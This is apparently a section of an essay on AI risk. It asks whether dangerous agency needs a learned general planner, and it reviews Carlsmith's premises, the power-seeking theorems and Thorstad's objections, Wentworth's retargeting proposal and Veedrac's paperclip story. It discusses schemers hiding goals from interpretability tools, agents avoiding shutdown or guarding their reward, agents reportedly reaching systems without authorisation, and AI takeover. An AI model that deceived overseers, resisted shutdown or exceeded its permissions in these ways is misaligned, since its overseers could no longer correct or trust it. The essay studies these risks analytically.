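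A messy system could still scheme. Carlsmith's opening examples of deception are a politician on the campaign trail, a job candidate and a child who wants a parent's pardon. Human goals are presumably messy, yet some people keep up a pretence for years. People can also plan for an enormous range of goals, so a system could have a general planner without having clean goals, as shard theory suggests. But scheming requires unusual consistency, since a single lapse can reveal it, and such consistency is difficult for a system whose errors become more random the longer it works.

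### A planner without a lasting goal

Even a perfect general planner isn't enough for these arguments, because a system can plan for a goal without having that goal itself. A planner that kept no goal after returning a plan would be dangerous if someone gave it a dangerous goal, but it would have no reason of its own to behave well now and betray its developers later.

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist challenged the assumption of a fixed goal in the post "Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?" (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with abilities about as broad as a person's.) Many accounts of AI risk describe a system with one final goal that never changes and an outer layer that uses all the system's abilities to serve that goal. Nostalgebraist agreed that such a system would be dangerous but saw no good reason to expect it. People are highly capable,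 but what they want changes as they learn and grow up.

Defenders of the assumption answer that a system with a goal has a reason to keep it, because a later version with a different goal wouldn't achieve the present one. This is a good argument about a system that already cares about the distant future, but it doesn't explain how a system comes to have such a goal. They also argue that a system with shifting or conflicting goals wastes effort and will tend to become more unified if it can reflect on itself. That pressure is real, but the coherence theorems don't show how strong it is, and a system might resolve its conflicts by compromise instead of adopting a single permanent goal.

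The commercial argument is more convincing. Developers want agents that can carry out a project over weeks or months, so they have an incentive to train systems that keep pursuing an aim despite distractions. Yet an aim that lasts for one project need not last beyond it. In many current agents, the aim is in text that the scaffold supplies, and it disappears when someone deletes that text. If the user's instructions are dangerous, the agent may do great harm, but its goal came from a person, not from training.

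Carlsmith describes a system between a mere planner and a schemer. It cares about its reward, but only within the current training episode, which is roughly the period training pushes it to consider. If no AI could seize power for at least six months and episodes lasted a week, this system would have no reason to help with a takeover, which would come after its episode ended. If it knew other AIs were planning one, it would inform on them for a large enough reward. It is also easier to test than a schemer, because it will misbehave openly if offered a reward for it, while a schemer might refuse the reward and keep waiting.

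Such a system would still take control of its reward if it could do so before the episode ended, and longer episodes would give it more time. A slight difference in what it had learned could also remove the limit. For instance, developers might record the reward in a database and sometimes correct it afterwards. If the system came to care that nobody ever lowered the recorded reward, it would have a reason to guard the database indefinitely.

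### Retargeting the search

If a general planner does exist as a distinct part of a network, developers might be able to use this to make the system safe. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes to "just retarget the search", which would take three steps:

- Find the system's internal concept of something we want it to pursue, such as what its user intends.
- Find the general-purpose search process.
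- Set the goal of the search to that concept.

Developers would write the goal in directly, so they wouldn't need to work out which training score produces the right one. This would eliminate the inner alignment problem, but they would still have to choose a good goal.

The plan assumes that the system has a suitable concept and that its search is retargetable. It also needs interpretability tools good enough to find and change both. Researchers can already replace one concept with another inside a language model, such as France with China, but they have not found a general planner to retarget. Wentworth accepts that either assumption may fail. He adds that a system without a retargetable search may not be very dangerous, if dangerous intelligence requires one. That condition is doubtful, because a system can do harm by other means.

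Rohin Shah raised a different difficulty in the discussion of *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. A network that can perform 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or a million, so most of the important work is in suggesting those plans. If the part that suggests them has adapted to the old goal, changing the goal of the search may achieve little. Another participant pointed out that Stockfish, like MuZero, would need new evaluations for any goal other than winning.

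Wentworth replied that planners can generate new heuristics by relaxation, and that many heuristics depend on the environment rather than the goal. If he is right, a retargeted system would lose little of its competence. If not, it might still pursue the new goal, but not well enough to compete with unaltered systems. How much that loss of competence matters depends on whether developers could retarget all the most capable systems or only a few.

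It may also be unclear which goal to replace. Suppose an agent is organising a conference. It searches for a venue, then for a train to get there for an inspection, then for a way to pay for the ticket. If developers replaced all these goals with "do what the user intends", the agent could no longer solve its subproblems. Wentworth would change only the outermost goal, from which the agent derives the others. Shah found this design plausible, but still expected real systems to rely more on specialised skills and less on search. A system with messy goals might have no outermost goal to change.

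Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about whether perfect tools for reading and editing the brain would let someone retarget an adult human. Shah expected they would not. Wentworth thought they basically would, since employers already give people all kinds of unfamiliar tasks, but he conceded that the result would be very different from a normal person. He said most people seldom use their general search and mostly rely on answers they have worked out before.

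Choosing the concept is risky too. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) warns that concepts of what we care about could exist inside a system and still be very fuzzy. A strong planner makes this worse because it searches for whatever fits the concept best, including strange cases where the concept no longer matches what people meant. Wentworth expects "what the user intends" to be easier to express in a system's own concepts than "human values". But he wouldn't trust the basic plan with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, because a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous.

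A deceptive system might hide its goal from the tools, so developers would probably have to begin retargeting during training, when the search is only partly formed. At that stage, the system might not yet have learned the concept they want it to pursue.

Finding the planner's goal could help developers even if they couldn't change it. They could stop training when they detected the wrong goal, adjust the data or the score, and start again. Repeated training would be expensive, but they might not need to complete each run, because they could check the goal as soon as the planner had formed.

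## Risk arguments that do not need one

If a network has no distinct planner, developers have no single goal to find and check, and the network may still be dangerous. Several arguments about AI risk depend mainly on what a system can do, so they would also apply to a bundle of heuristics with the same abilities.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives one of the most detailed of these arguments. It makes six claims about what will happen by 2070:

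1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced capabilities, make plans, and understand what they could do with power over people.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways, with serious results, such as more than a trillion dollars of damage in total.
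5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

The probability of each claim assumes the earlier claims are true, so the probability of the whole argument is the product of the six. Carlsmith estimated this at about 5% in 2021 and raised the estimate to more than 10% a year later.

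The first premise puts no constraint on a system's algorithm, though it sounds like a description of agent structure. Carlsmith's condition of "agentic planning" is that systems "make and execute plans, in pursuit of objectives", and do so "on the basis of models of the world". A system qualifies if we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it works out the results of its actions and picks the ones that serve its objectives. People qualify when they plan a trip or work out how to cut down a tree safely, though they also do many things by reflex, such as pulling a hand away from a hot stove. Carlsmith points out that all complex thinking consists of many simple steps, so learning that heuristics produce some behaviour "does not settle whether it is relevantly similar to travel-planning".

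He also doesn't assume that the system maximises expected utility, plans in every situation, or has simple or permanent objectives. It may even consist of many interacting systems that don't plan, like the services in Drexler's model.

A bundle of heuristics could therefore meet the condition if its rules worked together well enough. The rule-following walker in the maze doesn't meet it. We can predict its steps by assuming it is looking for a route, but only until it leaves a dead end and goes straight back in. A system with millions of rules might do what a planner would do in almost every situation it met. It would also need what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. It would have to use its model of the world to answer questions such as "what would happen if I tried to stop people from turning me off?" about as well as a person could, and use the answers in its plans. AlphaGo fails this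 test because its model covers only the Go board. A language model that answered the question well but acted on unrelated habits would also fail.

Carlsmith's argument doesn't need agency to have a single mechanism, but whether it does affects how likely some of the premises are. A system that seeks power against people's wishes will keep meeting obstacles that nobody prepared it for, and a bundle of heuristics is more likely to fail at those than a single mechanism is. Carlsmith gives reasons why systems that plan might not matter much. Tasks such as translating and classifying proteins don't seem to require planning, and companies may prefer specialised systems for many jobs. He also says the vagueness of concepts like planning is one of the most likely ways his argument could mislead.

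### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Carlsmith expects some systems to seek power because power helps with almost any objective. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a mathematical version of this idea. It studies environments with a finite number of states, in which a reward function gives each state a number. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

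Suppose that a robot in a hallway can either switch itself off for good or enter a workshop, where it can move between two benches for ever. Being off, being at bench 1 and being at bench 2 each pay a fixed reward per minute, and the robot maximises its average reward over the long run. If the rewards are 1, 2 and 3 coins, there are six ways to assign them:

| Off | Bench 1 | Bench 2 | Best choice |
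|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Enter the workshop |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Enter the workshop |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Enter the workshop |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Enter the workshop |

Entering the workshop is best in four cases out of six. Any three different rewards would give the same result, because the workshop contains two of the three states that could have the highest reward. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one region contains a copy of everything the agent could do in another, then, under some conditions on how the regions connect, entering the larger region is optimal for at least as many arrangements of the rewards as entering the smaller one. Designers often represent shutdown as a single state with no way out, so avoiding it is optimal for most arrangements.

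They define the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect, and V*(s) is the most reward it could collect from s onward. The discount rate γ is how much a reward one step later counts. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, being off has a power of 1/2. Standing at a bench has a power of 2/3, because the robot can go to the better of the two benches.

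A policy specifies only actions, so the theorem applies to any optimal policy, whether a planner, a set of rules or a lookup table produces the actions. It therefore does not require agency to have a simple core. But optimality is a very strong assumption to make about a trained network, and Turner and colleagues left learned policies to future work.

Turner took up that work in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes two extensions of the theory. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended it to any decision-making process whose objective someone can change by adjusting a parameter. Training may be such a process, since a different reward function may produce a network that pursues something else, even if nobody can retarget the finished network. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár argued that an agent that learns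 a goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. *The Veto Variable* stresses that such results describe tendencies across many possible goals, not any particular agent. It also notes Turner's argument that trained policies don't optimise reward.

Turner and Tadepalli's mathematics doesn't depend on the mechanism that produces an agent's behaviour, but their reason for expecting it to describe trained networks partly depends on planning. They speculate that a highly capable agent may use its model of the environment to optimise goals that it represents internally. Such an agent would be a learned optimiser.

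### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the theorems support the conclusion people draw from them. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that humanity permanently lost control. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes to receive his monthly salary, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. An argument for catastrophe has to establish the third claim, but the theorems are mostly about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown.

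In his most original objection, he imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of states that an agent can move between but never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If three dream states replace being off in our example, the highest reward could be in any of five states, so entering Dreamland is best in 60% of the arrangements and entering the workshop in 40%. By the reasoning that made most agents avoid shutdown, most agents would now enter Dreamland.

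Defenders of the theorems could answer that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them equally. But then we can't learn much by counting states, and we have to ask what the agent values. Defenders could instead accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case developers have an easy way to keep them from causing harm.

This is a strong objection to using the count as a forecast, because the count depends on how we divide the world into states. Developers also don't assign rewards at random. Thorstad gives the example of someone who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of assigning moral value to these four actions rank a bad one highest, but that is no reason to expect a fairly decent person to choose a bad one. The objection is weaker against a more modest claim, that a carelessly chosen goal will often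 give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. Thorstad nearly grants this claim when he says that such results show at most that designers should use some judgement.

Thorstad also objects that the theorems describe agents clever enough to overthrow humanity but model them with simple reinforcement learning. This objection is less convincing, because the theorems restrict only what an agent does and so would cover a very sophisticated thinker. But he is right that real agents may not value each state on its own. For example, an agent may care whether someone has kept a promise, which depends on what happened earlier.

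A bundle of heuristics might also come to seek power without working out that power is useful. If agents that ask for extra permissions and keep spare copies of their work finish more tasks, training would strengthen both habits directly. These habits are worrying, but easier to deal with than a plan. If an administrator refuses the extra permissions, a planner can look for another way to get them, whereas a system with only the habit may just ask again.

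### Powerful plans without an agent

In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, the pseudonymous writer Veedrac argues that a system could be dangerous even if it wanted nothing. Veedrac makes the argument through a story about a very capable model that predicts text. The model has no goals and no memory between uses, and each pass through the network does at most about ten seconds' worth of human thought. It consists of "a pile of specific hacks" and a great deal of memorised material, with no compact core of intelligence.

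A model's owner asks it for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, the model returns a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs all the code. The model has learned to give good answers, and a program that tries many ideas at once is a good answer. It returns the program for that reason, not because it wants the owner to run it.

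In the story the owner doesn't run the program, but Veedrac describes what might happen if it ran. It might crash or place some unwanted orders. But one copy of the model might detect that the copies are badly coordinated and write code to track the time left. Another might add a shared database of results. In time there could be a large, well-organised system devoted to paperclips, though the model at its centre would be no cleverer than before.

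Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from being extremely good at general tasks, because this makes dangerous plans achievable, and that agents are one convenient way to carry out those plans. In the discussion below the post, Veedrac points out that a dog is an agent, but that this doesn't make it dangerous.

One commenter objected that a highly optimised answer can be harmless, such as an extremely precise measurement of a piece of wood. Veedrac replied that a measurement is safe because the answer can vary so little. If someone asked instead for the shortest program that would cause such a measurement, the answer could affect the world in many more ways. Another commenter thought it misleading to separate planning from acting, because an agent has to keep thinking while it carries out a plan. Veedrac answered that the system in the story does keep thinking, since it produces each step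 when it is needed.

Today's agents are evidence for Veedrac's point, because their scaffolds routinely run the model's code. The owner's caution now seems like the less realistic part of the story.

The story is weaker as evidence about heuristics, because it shows one way things could go wrong but not how likely a collection of heuristics is to write a plan that works in circumstances unlike its training. A model that could return a good plan for almost any request would do the same job as a general planner, even without a shared mechanism inside. So Veedrac's argument doesn't require wants or a compact core, but it does require very broad competence. *Agents are dangerous* argues that agents are more dangerous than optimisation alone, because the uses of a general-purpose search are limited only by its world model. It calls the effect of having only approximate agent structure "very unclear".

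METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how AI agents under test reached real computer systems without authorisation in 2026. This shows that present agents can already take harmful, unauthorised action over many steps, whatever mechanism produces their behaviour. The behaviour doesn't identify the mechanism, which could be a learned general planner, a large set of well-practised hacking skills, or written reasoning that a scaffold feeds back to the model.

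### A tangle of alien drives

Yudkowsky and Soares make an argument in their book that might seem to suit a system without a core. They expect training to produce many strange drives that happen to lead to good behaviour in training. With so many drives, at least one will probably be open-ended, meaning that the system could always satisfy it a little better with more matter and energy. They conclude that a powerful enough system would take over.

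In a 2025 essay written shortly before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith accepts that AI systems may well have alien drives but doesn't think it follows that they would try to take over. An open-ended drive gives a system some reason to take over, but other drives, such as an aversion to deceiving people or to the consequences of a failed attempt, may outweigh it. Yudkowsky and Soares can ignore these other drives only if taking over is so easy that the system would sacrifice almost nothing by doing it. Carlsmith doesn't expect it to be that easy for the first systems capable enough to help with safety research.

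In a system that is a bundle of heuristics, one open-ended drive makes the whole system dangerous only if it can draw on the system's other abilities. An ambitious person can use charm, arithmetic and knowledge of law to get what they want. But if the heuristics are loosely connected, a drive to collect something might control only the few skills that training had connected to it.

Carlsmith mainly argues that an AI system can behave strangely in some situations without behaving catastrophically in the situations that matter. Programs that recognise cats can make mistakes no person would make when someone alters a picture in just the right way. They evidently don't see cats as we do, but they are reliable enough for most uses, even on new kinds of picture. Similarly, an AI system might care about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty in training but differs from it in some odd cases.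 If the two also match whenever the system could seize power, the difference will do no great harm.

This tolerance for error depends on what the drives are for. Carlsmith grants that if a system optimised the whole future for a slightly wrong goal, the result could be worthless to us. But developers could instead aim for a system that follows instructions and refuses certain actions. A rough concept can be good enough for refusing a bad action, just as it can be for recognising a cat. Maximising a goal is more like designing the most catlike image possible, which exposes flaws in the concept that don't matter for recognition.

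The comparison is helpful, but cat pictures aren't normally chosen to exploit weaknesses in the program that classifies them. An agent that has to make as much money as possible without lying has a reason to find schemes that don't quite count as lying. Carlsmith calls this problem the "nearest unblocked neighbor" and thinks that even drives much like ours wouldn't remove it. Repetition makes it worse, since an agent that refused a dangerous action 99.9% of the time would probably lapse at least once in 1,000 independent temptations. A single lapse need not be a disaster if other systems can help contain it, but Carlsmith still says that relying on such drives in systems smarter than people "seems extremely dangerous".

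### Accidents, misuse and failing institutions

A system without a stable goal might fail erratically. The "hot mess" study found that models tend to fail this way on long tasks, and such failures resemble industrial accidents. Carlsmith's 2021 report contrasts ordinary accidents with power-seeking. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or to outwit the people containing it. Similarly, a system that doesn't seek power can cause a great deal of harm, but no more than its existing power allows, and it won't resist when people step in. Carlsmith therefore finds it much harder to see how such a failure could become an existential catastrophe.

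That limit is less reassuring if people have already given AI systems a lot of power. If an agent makes a serious mistake on one task in 100,000, and companies use copies of it for ten million tasks a day, the copies will make 100 serious mistakes every day. If the copies share a weakness, a single unusual event could also make thousands of them fail together, perhaps in hospitals, banks and power stations that rely on one another.

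People can also supply the goals and plans themselves. Stuxnet, a computer program, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. Its makers set the goal and planned the operation, neither of which the program could do. A government or criminal group could use AI in the same way, choosing the targets and leaving the system to find security flaws or write persuasive messages. Someone who already has a plan may need only one or two specialised abilities from the system, though a general planner would make misuse easier because it would help with whatever goal its user had.

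Institutions can fail without anyone intending harm. A company may release a system it knows to be unreliable because a competitor is about to release one. Officials may approve a system's recommendations without checking them, until nobody in the office can do the work without it. These failures depend little on how the system arrives at its recommendations.

### The hopeful reading

If agency has no core, there are good reasons for hope. If Yudkowsky is wrong that engineering and manipulation share machinery, a system may have to practise manipulating people to learn how, and developers could leave that practice out of its training. They could also leave out dangerous parts of biology, and general problem-solving ability wouldn't easily fill the gap. Dangerous abilities would tend to improve gradually and one at a time, so testers would have a chance to see a clumsy version of each before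 a competent one appeared.

The good behaviour of present systems is also some evidence about how hard alignment is. Carlsmith complains that people who treat every strange failure as evidence that alignment is hard often learn nothing from the many cases where models behave well in new situations. He thinks that if a tangle of heuristics already produces this much good behaviour, a larger one might do as well or better.

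Some dangerous abilities are hard to leave out of an AI system because they are also useful. A system that can find security flaws in order to repair them can do most of what an attacker needs. Developers have a commercial reason to train for nearly every valuable skill, so a system may become very broad even if it learns each skill separately. An agent with access to a search engine can also look up some of what its developers left out. Gradual progress can also be fast. If the length of task that agents can finish doubles every few months, testers may have little time to study a clumsy version before a competent one replaces it.

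### How much a planner adds to the risk

We can see how these arguments combine with the ones that need a planner by working through a sum. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 0.30 if advanced AI systems contain a learned general planner and 0.15 if they don't. The total risk is

total = p × 0.30 + (1 − p) × 0.15

where p is the probability that they contain one. Someone who starts out fairly sure of a planner and then becomes doubtful might lower p from 0.9 to 0.3:

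| Probability of a planner | Risk with a planner | Risk without a planner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.270 | 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015 | 0.285 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.090 | 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105 | 0.195 |

The probability of a planner falls by two-thirds, but the total risk falls by only about a third, because much of the risk remains without a planner. This result depends heavily on the figure of 0.15. If accidents, misuse and the other dangers in this section came to only 0.02, the total would fall from 0.272 to 0.104, or by more than 60%. Two people can therefore agree on how likely a planner is and still disagree about how much that probability affects the total risk.
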